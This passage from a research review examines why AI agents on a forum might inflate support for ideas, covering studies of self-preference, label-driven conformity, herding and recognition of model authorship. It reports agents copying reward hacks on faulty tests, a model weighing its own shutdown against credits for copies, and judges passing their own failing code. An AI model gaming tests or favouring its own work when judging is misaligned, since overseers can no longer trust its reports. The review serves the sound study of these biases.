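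To test whether those papers deserved more citations, eight experts completed 53 of the prompts between them. Their combined choices looked random. The tenth of papers they cited most received 18.9 per cent of their citations, against 18.7 per cent expected by chance, and they agreed with the leading models no more than chance would predict. But one person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, and the experts' individual preferences may have cancelled out. The result makes it less likely that the models had found an obvious standard of relevance, but it does not prove that their shared preference was mistaken.

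The researchers then tested how much a mixture of models would reduce the excess overlap, which is how much more the bibliographies overlapped than random ones would. An equal mixture of all eleven models left 72 per cent of the average model's excess overlap. The best mixture, which used only the three models with the weakest preferences, left about 55 per cent. The best single model left about 60 per cent, so mixing models helped only a little more than choosing a good one.

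These results depended on the limit of ten citations. In trial runs without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from random. A shared preference could therefore have less effect on Moltbook, where upvotes are unlimited, unless agents upvote sparingly.

### Agents that start close together

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how people and AI agents settle on common wording. Groups of 24 described a tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, participants worked in random pairs. Each wrote one sentence about the figure, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. More similar sentences earned a higher payoff.

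The agents all ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Before anyone had read a partner's sentence, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's, which is a direct sign of a shared prior.

In a group with three agents, the final descriptions were slightly more alike than in an all-human group. With 8 agents, final agreement was 23 per cent weaker than among people alone, and with 12 it was 14.5 per cent weaker. Agreement recovered with 18 agents, but the group had settled on the agents' kind of description, which listed triangles and squares where people had talked of a sitting rabbit. In every group with at least 8 agents, people moved further towards the agents' initial wording than the agents moved towards the people's.

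Similar starting points were not enough to give agents this influence. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family for the 8 agents, its wording varied more from round to round, and final agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725. The larger model's agents gave people more consistent wording to match. People agreed less with the final description in the group with 18 agents than in the group with 3, even though both groups had converged strongly.

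Judging by the number of participants, the experiment had only one group for each proportion of agents, so the exact pattern may not repeat. Unlike a forum, the game also paid people to match their partners. Every agent was a copy of one model, so the experiment shows how a bloc of copies can move a group towards its wording, but not that agents from different companies would form such a bloc.

### What other companies' models would add

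Adding other models can weaken one model's favouritism, as in Xu and colleagues' hiring experiment, but it cannot remove a taste that all the models share. If Claude, GPT and Gemini agents all upvote a tenet because of that shared taste, a visitor may count their votes as three independent opinions when they amount to little more than one.

If this view is right, copies and unrelated models upvote at the same rate, so inflation as defined earlier would be zero. Measuring how much support the shared taste adds would require a comparison with people or with models that lack the taste.

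If agents wrote every post themselves, a general liking for model prose would lift all posts equally and leave the ranking unchanged. But models also agree about which model writes best. In Laurito and colleagues' data, the general appeal of different writers varied by 18 to 26 percentage points within each collection. A doctrine from a model with widely popular prose could therefore gain votes among agents from every company.

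The best reason to expect mixing models to help more comes from a later part of Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment. Eight models from OpenAI and Google continued for further rounds, in which model-written papers were added to the pool. The correlation between the models' preferences was 0.68 for the real papers but only 0.20 for the model-written ones. Each model still had stable favourites among the model-written papers, but these differed from model to model.

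Under a standard formula, the average of *k* opinions with an average correlation of *r* is about as reliable as the average of *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent opinions. Eight models are then equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones when they judge the real papers and 3.3 when they judge the model-written papers. Models also write most posts on a forum of agents, so mixing models from different companies may help more there than the results on real papers suggest. Eight models would still be equivalent to fewer than four independent ones.

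## The third view: agents follow labels and vote counts, not authorship

Recognition and shared taste both attribute agreement to something in the text. If agents instead defer to labels and vote counts, they could support a doctrine like Crustafarianism because it comes from the right kind of account or because other agents have already upvoted it, even if they are indifferent to its prose.

### Whose answer it is

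To separate the effect of a label from that of the text, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reduced each peer's contribution to a single letter, which has no style to recognise. A model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked again in a fresh conversation, this time listing the answers of seven fictional participants, who all chose the same wrong letter. Conformity is how often the model gave up its correct answer for theirs.

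The experiment tested 12 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on nine sets of questions, on topics such as line lengths, science and logic. When the prompt did not say who the participants were, the models conformed 13.3 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a sentence that placed the model in a group, and put a group name beside each participant's answer. Averaged over three kinds of group, conformity rose to 16.7 per cent when the participants belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6 per cent when they belonged to the other group.

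| Groups | Conformity to own group | Conformity to other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The last row is the closest to the case of copies. The rise from 13.3 to 16.4 per cent was not statistically significant, although 10 of the 12 models conformed more to their own family. Soffer and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to one model, Llama-3.2-3B. It conformed to unlabelled participants 40.8 per cent of the time, while no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent, and every label made it conform less. Without this model, the rise is 4.4 percentage points and significant. This is weaker evidence than a significant rise across all 12 models would have been, because the model was excluded on the basis of its results.

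The fall to 6.9 per cent was significant with all 12 models included. But GPT was the other family in every trial, so the models may have been reacting to GPT's reputation rather than to the fact that it was a different family.

The colour groups were meaningless, yet they produced the widest gap in the table. A label can therefore influence a model that has no real tie to its peers. If that carries over to a forum, membership of the Church of Molt could influence agents in the same way, even across models from different companies. Agents recognising their own writing could not explain agreement between those models, because such recognition depends on a shared model.

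Dissent did little to reduce conformity either, although a single dissenter sharply reduces it among people. In some trials, one of the seven participants gave the correct answer. This made no difference when the dissenter belonged to the same group as the majority. When the dissenter was an outsider and the majority belonged to the model's own group, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent.

These effects weakened when the researchers asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering. Conformity to unlabelled participants fell to 6.7 per cent. Conformity was 8.1 per cent for the model's own group and 5.6 per cent for the other, and neither differed significantly from 6.7. Only the colour groups still had a small effect. Agents that reason before they vote may therefore be less influenced by labels, though a forum gives them many more chances to be swayed than the single reply in this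 experiment.

### "Your own selection"

Most forum posts have no correct answer to check them against. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested labels on a task that also has no correct answer. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Because every model chose from the same sentences, no selection contained the phrasing of the model that made it.

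The researchers paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models that the judge had rated about equally without labels. The judge then rated each selection again, sometimes under the label "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model". The first label produced ratings 0.43 points higher than the second, whichever model had made the selection. Actual authorship made a difference of 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The judges had also shown no overall preference for their own unlabelled selections once the researchers controlled for quality and dropped two judges that barely distinguished between selections.

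All ten judges gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own than to selections labelled as another model's. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges rated selections higher under the "own" label and lower under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its ratings under both labels, but more under the "other" label.

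The researchers repeated the test with full-length research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility, so it evidently does more than make judges generous.

These results agree with Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, in which swapping the labels shifted the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 towards news summaries they had not written. They also complicate the case for recognition. A model that responds to being told "this is yours" might respond in the same way if it recognised its own style, but the label experiments do not show that it recognises it.

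On a forum, an agent could usually learn from a label at most that the author runs on the same model, and models treat that differently from being told the text is "your own". Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, placed models in a fictional environment where each instance earns credits, pays for its upkeep and shuts down if it runs out. A model chose between options that gave different amounts to itself and to another instance. The researchers varied how the prompt described the other instance.

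GPT-5.6 Sol valued a credit for the other instance as highly as one for itself when the prompt called that instance its "continuation" or "fork", or described it as having different weights but similar goals. It valued the other instance's credits less in the remaining conditions. The continuation and the fork differed only in name, since both had the model's whole conversation up to that point. Yet Sol often accepted its own shutdown in return for 10,000 extra credits for a continuation, and almost never did so for a fork.

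Claude Fable 5.1 was about as generous to nearly every other instance as to itself, whether or not the other instance shared its weights. The main exception was an instance that spent its spare credits on video games. Fable favoured its own copies only when the prompt described the game as an evaluation that would run many times and score the model on its average credits. Perrault and Wilder caution that changing the framing can dramatically alter current models' behaviour, so the results may not carry over to other settings. But they give no reason to assume that agents will side with an author merely because it is labelled a copy.

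### What gives a label its force

Agents on a forum can see a group's label and also the history of how its members treat one another. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated the label from the history. Eight agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names, played ten rounds of a sharing game. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Afterwards, each agent made a series of single decisions, with or without the labels and with or without a record of the earlier rounds. Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives its own group's candidate minus the number it gives the other candidate.

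In a version where agents could keep no points, the label alone produced strong favouritism in 12 of 15 OpenAI models, with a median of about 6 points. When agents could keep any points they didn't give away, the median fell to about 2. The record of earlier rounds then mattered more, adding between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the models. This effect extended to strangers who had the group's label but had not played.

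Chen then replaced the real record with scripted ones. If the script showed everyone dividing points equally, favouritism nearly disappeared. If it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, all 15 models favoured the other group too. So the agents copied what the record showed their group's members doing, rather than having a fixed bias towards their own group.

GPT-6 Astra illustrates why this matters for a forum. In the live games it divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies and seemed unaffected by group labels. After reading a scripted record in which each group favoured its own members, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. A record of only the others' choices produced favouritism of 5.0 points, while a record of only its own past choices had almost no effect. Its fairness in the live games was therefore partly a response to the fair play it had started.

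The 11 stronger models favoured an outsider who had been generous over a member of their own group who had been stingy, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. Hiding the labels and giving the candidates new names nearly eliminated favouritism in 14 of the 15 models. This fits the prediction that support falls when a site hides its authors' identities.

A voter gives up nothing by upvoting, which makes voting more like the version of the game in which labels had a strong effect. The comparison is imperfect because an agent in the game had to divide a fixed ten points between two candidates, while a voter can be generous to both. The results also depend on the prompt's wording, since a plain-prose version removed the effect of history in some of the smaller models.

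### Votes that attract votes

An agent herds when seeing what earlier participants chose leads it to choose the same thing. Herding can make a popular post more popular even if no later agent judges its content. The standard demonstration with people is the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts. Participants chose from 48 unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets. When they could see how often others had downloaded each song, success became more unequal, and different songs won in different markets.

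Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted the experiment for language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from its training, and presented them as text without sound. The agents took turns. Each chose four songs by title, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one. Each agent had a persona with its own background and favourite genres, so the agents in a population were copies with different instructions, much like copies on a forum.

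The researchers ran 13 models, each in a separate set of 17 "worlds":

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no information about other agents' choices.
- In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents per world saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles in random order.
- In eight worlds with strong influence, 720 agents per world saw the same counts, with the most recommended songs at the top.

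The independent world shows what a model's agents recommend when they cannot follow one another. To measure how far an influenced world departs from it, Hashemi and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is song *i*'s share of all recommendations in the influenced world, and *q*ᵢ is its share in the independent world. If the shares are identical, *D* is zero. Suppose there are two songs, each with half of the recommendations in the independent world. If visible counts shift the shares to 60 and 40 per cent, *D* is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or about 0.02 with natural logarithms. If they shift the shares to 90 and 10 per cent, *D* is about 0.37. The measure therefore gives large departures much more weight than small ones.

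Visible counts increased divergence in all 13 models. On average, divergence was about nine times that of people in the original Music Lab under weak influence, and four times under strong influence. Models that do not reason before answering diverged two to three times as far as those that do. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

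A second measure, unpredictability, is the difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same conditions, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. Without visible counts it was close to zero for every model, so a song's success was largely repeatable. With counts it rose for every model, and models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Three reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

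The earliest agents had a lasting effect. The choices of the first 30 agents in a world predicted later agents' choices better than the songs' independent appeal did, in all 13 models under strong influence and in 12 under weak influence. The songs' appeal still mattered, since songs that did well in the independent world also tended to do well in the influenced ones.

People in the Music Lab often recovered from a misleading start. The researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked which half better matched the independent ranking. Among people, the later half matched better in 15 of 16 worlds. The correlation with independent appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the markets with weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 in those with strong influence. Among the models, the change varied between worlds and averaged close to zero under strong influence.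 A longer run might have corrected a misleading start, but 720 agents were not enough to do so reliably.

The human comparison is only a rough guide. People listened to as many recordings as they liked and downloaded songs, while the agents read lyrics and always chose four songs. Position in the list also affected people much more than most of the models. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that the human response to the counts may therefore be weaker than it looks, which would make the gap between people and models larger. Comparisons with the models' own independent worlds avoid these problems and are better evidence that the counts caused the herding.

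The limit of four songs probably made herding stronger. When the researchers let agents choose 12, divergence and unpredictability fell, but the main pattern remained. Counts may therefore matter less on a forum with unlimited upvotes, though they could still determine which posts an agent opens first.

Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* that the setting can also change how much agents respond to popularity. They simulated the Chinese microblogging site Weibo with 558 agents, all on one small Qwen model. The agents saw each post's likes and reshares and chose whether to read, like, repost or quote it. The settings differed in how many posts an agent saw and in what the prompt described as usual behaviour. The counts came from the agents' own choices, and the researchers didn't run a version without them, so a post with many likes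 may have kept gaining partly because it was more appealing.

### From votes to opinions and norms

An agent can vote with the majority without adopting the idea it votes for. In Usman and Williamson's artificial forum, the ranked feed made the wording of posts slightly more similar, both among the four smaller models and among the three larger ones.

The ranked feed reliably spread vocabulary, but its effect on opinion was much less certain. The researchers measured what share of the agents that began on one designated side of the question were still on that side at the end. With the ranked feed, this share fell by 3.9 percentage points among the smaller models, mostly because of one model, Qwen 3.5 4B. Among the larger models it fell by 1 point, which could easily be chance.

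The experiment also compared the persuasive effect of one account with that of four. The researchers added accounts that argued for a fixed side. In some trials one account made the argument, and in others four took turns, but each ordinary agent saw the same number of these posts either way. On an opinion scale from −3 to 3, four accounts moved the smaller models 0.057 points more than one account did, and the larger models 0.040 points less. Neither difference was statistically significant. This suggests that a dozen copies repeating a tenet would persuade other agents mainly by making them see it more often, and that one account posting as often could do the same.

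Behaviour can spread more readily than opinion when a group appears to approve of it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that their instructions forbade. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing marked the cheat as accepted, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

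One comparison in Vaid's study is evidence against self-preference. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the prompt presented it as a teammate's, but only 72 of 84 copied the same code when the prompt presented it as their own earlier attempt. Approval doesn't fully explain the copying, since many agents copied the cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. The cheat also let agents pass a test that honest code could not, a practical advantage that a religious tenet doesn't offer.

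Models also differ widely in how far they follow a group. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test every time. In Chen's sharing game, it mostly declined to favour its own group even after seeing other members do so, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed their groups. A forum of Claude agents could therefore be more or less prone to herding depending on the version.

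### Popular posts and mixed crowds

If agents follow vote counts, a popular post keeps gaining votes whoever wrote it. Suppose a site shows the same post to two comparable audiences, with a false total of 5 votes for one and 500 for the other. The post should gain more new votes from the audience that sees 500, and the difference should be about the same whether the voters are copies of the model that wrote the post or unrelated models.

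Under this view, copies and unrelated models upvote at equal rates, so there is no inflation as defined earlier. The vote total is still a misleading measure of how many agents like the idea. If the first 30 votes largely decide which posts the next 690 agents support, those 690 votes add much less evidence than they appear to.

If a site displayed "runs on Claude" beside a post and Claude agents favoured the post for that reason, they would upvote it more often and inflate its vote count. This would happen even if a different model had written the post, and it would stop if the site removed the label.

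None of this shows that copies herd more than a mixed crowd, because Hashemi and colleagues filled each population with a single model, as did Usman and Williamson. Copies might herd more because they all react to a vote count in the same way, so few agents resist an early lead. However, the 13 models in the song experiment differed greatly in how much they herded. A mixed population might herd more than some of its models would alone and less than others, without the mixing itself reducing herding.

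*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixed population in a simpler kind of experiment, a naming game with 24 agents, eight on each of three models. The labels were meaningless five-letter strings, and each agent remembered the last 20 it had heard. In each step, one agent looked at its memory and said a label, and another agent added that label to its own memory. At the start, agents on the same model all had the same label in memory, and each model had a different label.

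In all seven model families that Minegishi and colleagues tested, the strongest model's label became the shared one more often than the other models' labels. When they mixed three models of similar size, Gemma 4, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5, the labels won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The agents had no information about who had said a label, so they could not have favoured their own model's speakers. The researchers suggest that larger models' labels have an advantage because these models repeat the majority view in their memory more consistently. The result does not establish whether a mixed population herds less than a uniform one.

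Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to the case of copies. They had groups of seven agents judge whether news claims were true. In some groups, one central agent made the final decision after collecting the others' judgements. They report that these central agents leaned towards peers running the same model, but this could be because copies start with similar leanings rather than because they defer to each other. A formula based on each agent's stated confidence also combined the judgements, which leaves less room for the model's own reaction to its peers.

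A more direct test would repeat the song experiment with 720 agents drawn from several models and compare the mixed population's divergence with the average for the same models run separately. If the mixed population diverged less than that average, diversity would be reducing the herding, and populations of copies would be more vulnerable to herding than their members' individual habits suggest.

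## Can models recognise their own writing, and does that cause the preference?

Unlike deference, recognition could cause the preference whatever a site displays, but only if models can detect their own writing and favour a text because of it. The evidence that they can detect it has become much stronger since 2024, but it is much harder to establish whether this changes their verdicts.

### The early failures

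In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson and colleagues (2024) had ten models write questions meant to reveal who was answering. Each model then tried to pick out its own answer from several. None did so consistently. The models tended to pick whichever answer seemed best, and they largely agreed on which models gave the best answers, as the shared-taste view would predict.

A year later, *Know Thyself?* also tested ten models. Only four ever named themselves as the author of a text, and the models' guesses were heavily biased towards GPT and Claude. GPT-4's success at recognising its own news summaries therefore looks like an exception, and it depended mostly on seeing two summaries side by side.

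### Naming the company behind a text

Recent models do far better on a task that looks harder. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces that 34 models from 11 companies wrote from the same 75 prompts. Five models then read one text at a time and named the developer, model family and version as precisely as they could. They had no list of candidates, no writing samples and no web access. They also had to list the text's major features, quote a passage for each, and explain which features decided the answer.

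| Model asked | Right company: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Right company: texts from the other eight | Right company: its own company's texts | Right version: all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 95.7% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 94.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 0.1% |
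| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 5.5 and Argon each named the right company for about 98 per cent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Fable 5.2 made only two mistakes. Their explanations were mostly about style, such as the quiet endings of Claude's stories and the spaces around dashes in its news articles, GPT's hedging and aphorisms, and Gemini's heavy use of adjectives. Sol scored 82.7 per cent on OpenAI's texts, but this is weak evidence that it recognised them, because it answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly everything.

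The early failures may partly reflect weaker models. Desai and colleagues tested models on a related task, judging whether a text's ideas came from a person or an AI, and likewise for its prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2, from 2025, and 91 per cent for Fable 5.2.

### No special insight into one's own text

The three strongest models in the table were all slightly worse at identifying their own company's texts than those of the other two big companies. Opus 5.5 identified Anthropic as the source of 62 of the 74 texts it had written, while Google's Argon did so for 71 of the same 74.

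None of them could reliably name a recent version either. Opus 5.5 named the exact version for about half the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but never for the 24 models released in 2026, including itself. Fable 5.2 did so for one text in 1,792. They usually named an older model from the same company.

Desai and colleagues suggest that exposure explains this pattern. A model can learn a style from examples in its training data, but the web contains little or no text by a new model while it is still being trained. If so, models recognise their own text in much the same way as anyone else's, and a newly released model has little basis for recognising its own.

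This ability is weaker than self-recognition as defined earlier, which requires a model to tell its copies' text from everyone else's. An agent running on Opus 5.5 could probably identify a long post as Claude's, but it could not tell whether the author ran on Opus 5.5 or an older Claude. Any favouritism based on this ability would therefore tend to benefit Claude agents in general, not only the agent's copies. To treat the post as its own, the agent would also have to think of itself as Claude, and its persona file may give it another identity.

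### When another company's model writes like Claude

The effect might extend beyond Claude agents. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89 per cent of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Fable 5.2 usually identified Moonshot as the source of texts by the company's two previous releases, doing so for 93 per cent of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77 per cent of Kimi K2.6's.

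One possible cause is distillation, or training one model on another's output, which can pass on the other model's style. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. But a model that does not recognise a text could also be guessing when it names a famous company. To distinguish between these explanations, Desai and colleagues checked which features the models cited as reasons for their answers. For most of the texts by open models that were wrongly credited to Claude, the models cited few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests guessing. The exceptions were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. All three judging models found the same dry wit in their texts as in Claude's, and far less often in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models.

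An earlier study, *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar resemblance in how agents act. Yang and colleagues gave 18 models customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and measured how often each model made the same optional choices as Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared optional choices because every successful agent has to take the required steps, whatever its habits. For example, an agent must call the cancellation tool to cancel a flight, but it can choose whether to look up the reservation first.

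The reasoning version of Kimi K2 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 82.6 per cent of these choices, slightly more than Anthropic's Opus 4.1 did (81.0 per cent). On a scale from 1 to 5 for similarity of wording, Kimi K2 scored 3.65, Opus 4.1 3.85 and GPT-5 2.70. Kimi was the closest to Sonnet 4.5 of all the models from other companies, but this doesn't prove that Moonshot trained it on Claude's output.

If Kimi agents respond to Claude's style as Claude agents do, a researcher who counted them as unrelated readers would underestimate the inflation. A researcher could also overestimate it. Across the whole set of texts, Fable 5.2 was right only 51 per cent of the time when it named Anthropic, so agents that favoured whatever they took for Claude's writing would often favour the writing of other companies' models.

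### Being asked and merely reading

All these tests measure how a model answers when asked who wrote a text. Nobody asks agents this on Moltbook, and an agent may never consider whether Claude wrote a post.

The forum post in Dube and colleagues' example is also less favourable material because it is far shorter than the texts in Desai and colleagues' experiment, where the median length was 874 words for news articles and 2,008 for stories. Length made little difference to Opus 5.5, but Argon's accuracy on the three big companies' texts dropped from about 99 per cent for texts over 1,000 words to 94.7 per cent for texts of 500 to 999 words.

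Sol distinguished AI prose from human prose with 88.3 per cent accuracy when given a bare question and 89.8 per cent when given the full set of instructions, so a model may not need to work through a list of features. But even the bare question asks about authorship, so the result doesn't show that a model recognises the author unprompted.

Preference tests that never mention authorship are closer to ordinary reading, but they show only the judge's preference, not whether it recognised the text as its own. Researchers could look in a model's internal activity for signs of who wrote a text while the model reads it for another purpose. They would still have to show that this information affects the model's choice.

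### Swapping two words

If recognition causes the preference, making a text harder to recognise should weaken it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* tested this with five models and a reading test. Each model read a passage of about 4,200 words, chose one of four answers to a question and explained its choice. The models then judged pairs of these answers in which one was right and the other wrong. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

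In cases where the judge's own answer was the wrong one, the correlation between labelling an answer as its own and preferring it was 0.63. These cases are informative because a preference for the wrong answer cannot be justified.

A correlation between recognising an answer and preferring it could arise because recognition causes the preference, or because the judge agrees with the answer. Suppose a judge model would choose option B itself. It will rate the answer defending B as better, and when researchers ask which answer it wrote, it may choose the same one because it matches its own view. The two responses then match even if recognition had no effect on the preference.

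The researchers therefore had another model replace two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their answers less often and chose the rival's correct answer more often. To test whether the swaps had made the answers worse, the researchers showed the same altered answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. Those judges' preferences changed much less. In a check on 500 examples, people also rated the original and altered versions as equal in quality.

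These checks make lower quality an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a preference for familiar text. The researchers got the idea for the swaps from tools that detect AI text, which rely on a model being more sensitive to small changes in its own text than in other text. Two unexpected words could therefore make an answer less familiar, especially to the model that wrote it. A judge that merely prefers familiar text would then react most strongly to changes in its own answer, as the judges did.

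In the next experiment, each judge paraphrased its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Recognition and preference both rose, though both should have fallen if style were the only clue. The researchers suggest that once the styles matched, the judge relied on which answer it agreed with. They conclude that no rewriting could remove the preference completely, because that would require the judge's verdict to be independent of what it believes to be correct.

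*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewriting answers in a common style can reduce self-preference. The two findings may be compatible, because the two answers in the reading test always disagreed about a fact, so the judge still had a reason to side with its own after the styles matched. When answers differ mainly in presentation, a common style leaves the judge less reason to prefer its own.

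To set style against belief, the obfuscation researchers swapped the explanations, so that a judge's own explanation defended the rival's correct option and the rival's explanation defended the judge's wrong one. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the correct option, while the two weaker models became more likely to keep their wrong answers. The researchers read the first result as evidence that strong models favour their own writing even when it contradicts their original answer. But stronger models probably also write more convincing explanations. If judges simply followed the better explanation, strong judges would move towards the rival's option, as they did, and weak judges would move away from it, as they also did.

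A smaller test with computer code avoids part of this problem. The researchers restyled programs by two Llama models and checked that the new versions passed the same tests as the originals. The judges then recognised their own programs less often and made fewer mistakes in their favour. How well the programs worked cannot explain the change, but familiarity might, because restyling also makes code less familiar to the model that wrote it.

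### Failures that a judge overlooks

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether each output met a specific requirement, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. Judging one output at a time is closer to reading a feed than choosing between two versions would be. A program could check the requirements in two of the three collections, so the researchers knew when a judge had passed an output that should have failed.

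They measured self-preference as a ratio:

*R* = (share of its own failures that a judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming tests, GPT-5 passed 128 of its own 337 failures, or 38 per cent, compared with an average of 1.9 per cent for unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. The other 11 judges' ratios ranged from 0.83 to 6.

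GPT-5's mistakes may be subtler than those of weaker models, which would make them easier to miss. Pombal and colleagues therefore also examined the 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still more than five times as likely to pass its own program as to pass Sonnet's. The open model gpt-oss-120b, also from OpenAI, was lenient towards GPT-5 as well as itself, with a ratio of 9 for GPT-5's failures and 6 for its own.

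The researchers asked nine open models whether they had written each output, then split each model's own outputs by whether it had answered yes. Separately, they compared only outputs with similar perplexity. The last column below covers the quarter of outputs most familiar to each judge.

| Collection | Own outputs the judge claimed | Own outputs it did not claim | Most familiar quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
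| Following instructions | 1.16 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| Medical conversations | 1.01 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Programming | 1.88 | 0.72 | 1.48 |

The programming figures fit the recognition view, since judges were lenient towards programs they claimed as their own and strict with those they did not. But recognition made little difference for instruction-following. In the medical conversations, where a vote among five models stood in for the correct verdict, judges treated outputs they claimed much the same as other models' outputs. Recognising a text therefore does not reliably lead a model to favour it.

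Even in programming, a single blind spot could lead a model both to pass its own program and to say that it looks like its own work. A model that misunderstands a problem may write a program based on that misunderstanding, then misunderstand the problem in the same way when it judges the program.

The familiarity analysis suggests that perplexity does not explain the whole preference, at least for code. Among the quarter of programs each judge found most familiar, it was still about one and a half times as likely to pass a failing program if the program was its own, although the 95 per cent interval is wide (1.10 to 2.61). The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own programs for a reliable comparison. Familiarity also varies within a quarter, so a judge's own programs may still have been the most familiar ones in it. Pombal and colleagues did not combine the familiarity and recognition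 analyses. A stronger test would take programs that a judge finds equally familiar and compare those it claims as its own with the rest.

As a remedy, the researchers tested majority voting by judges from five model families, which resembles a mixed electorate. With this method, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20 to 4. The researchers attribute part of the remaining leniency to mistakes the judges share.

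### Changing the judge instead of the text

Rewriting a text always changes several things at once. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the text alone and altering the judging model's internal activity. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal values as it runs. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used such vectors on Llama 3.1 8B as it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. To determine whether Llama's choice was justified, the study had three models from other families vote on which summary was better.

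The researchers made one vector by averaging Llama's internal values over its unbiased verdicts and subtracting the average over its biased ones. With authorship hidden, this vector reversed 97 per cent of Llama's unjustified choices of its own summary. But it also reversed 87 per cent of Llama's justified choices of its own summary, and only 23 per cent of its choices of GPT-3.5's. In effect, the vector mostly pushed Llama towards GPT-3.5's summary, whether or not that summary was better. The researchers fitted a second vector by optimisation. It also reversed 97 per cent of the unjustified choices, but reversed about half of Llama's justified choices of its own summary and about half of its justified choices of GPT-3.5's.

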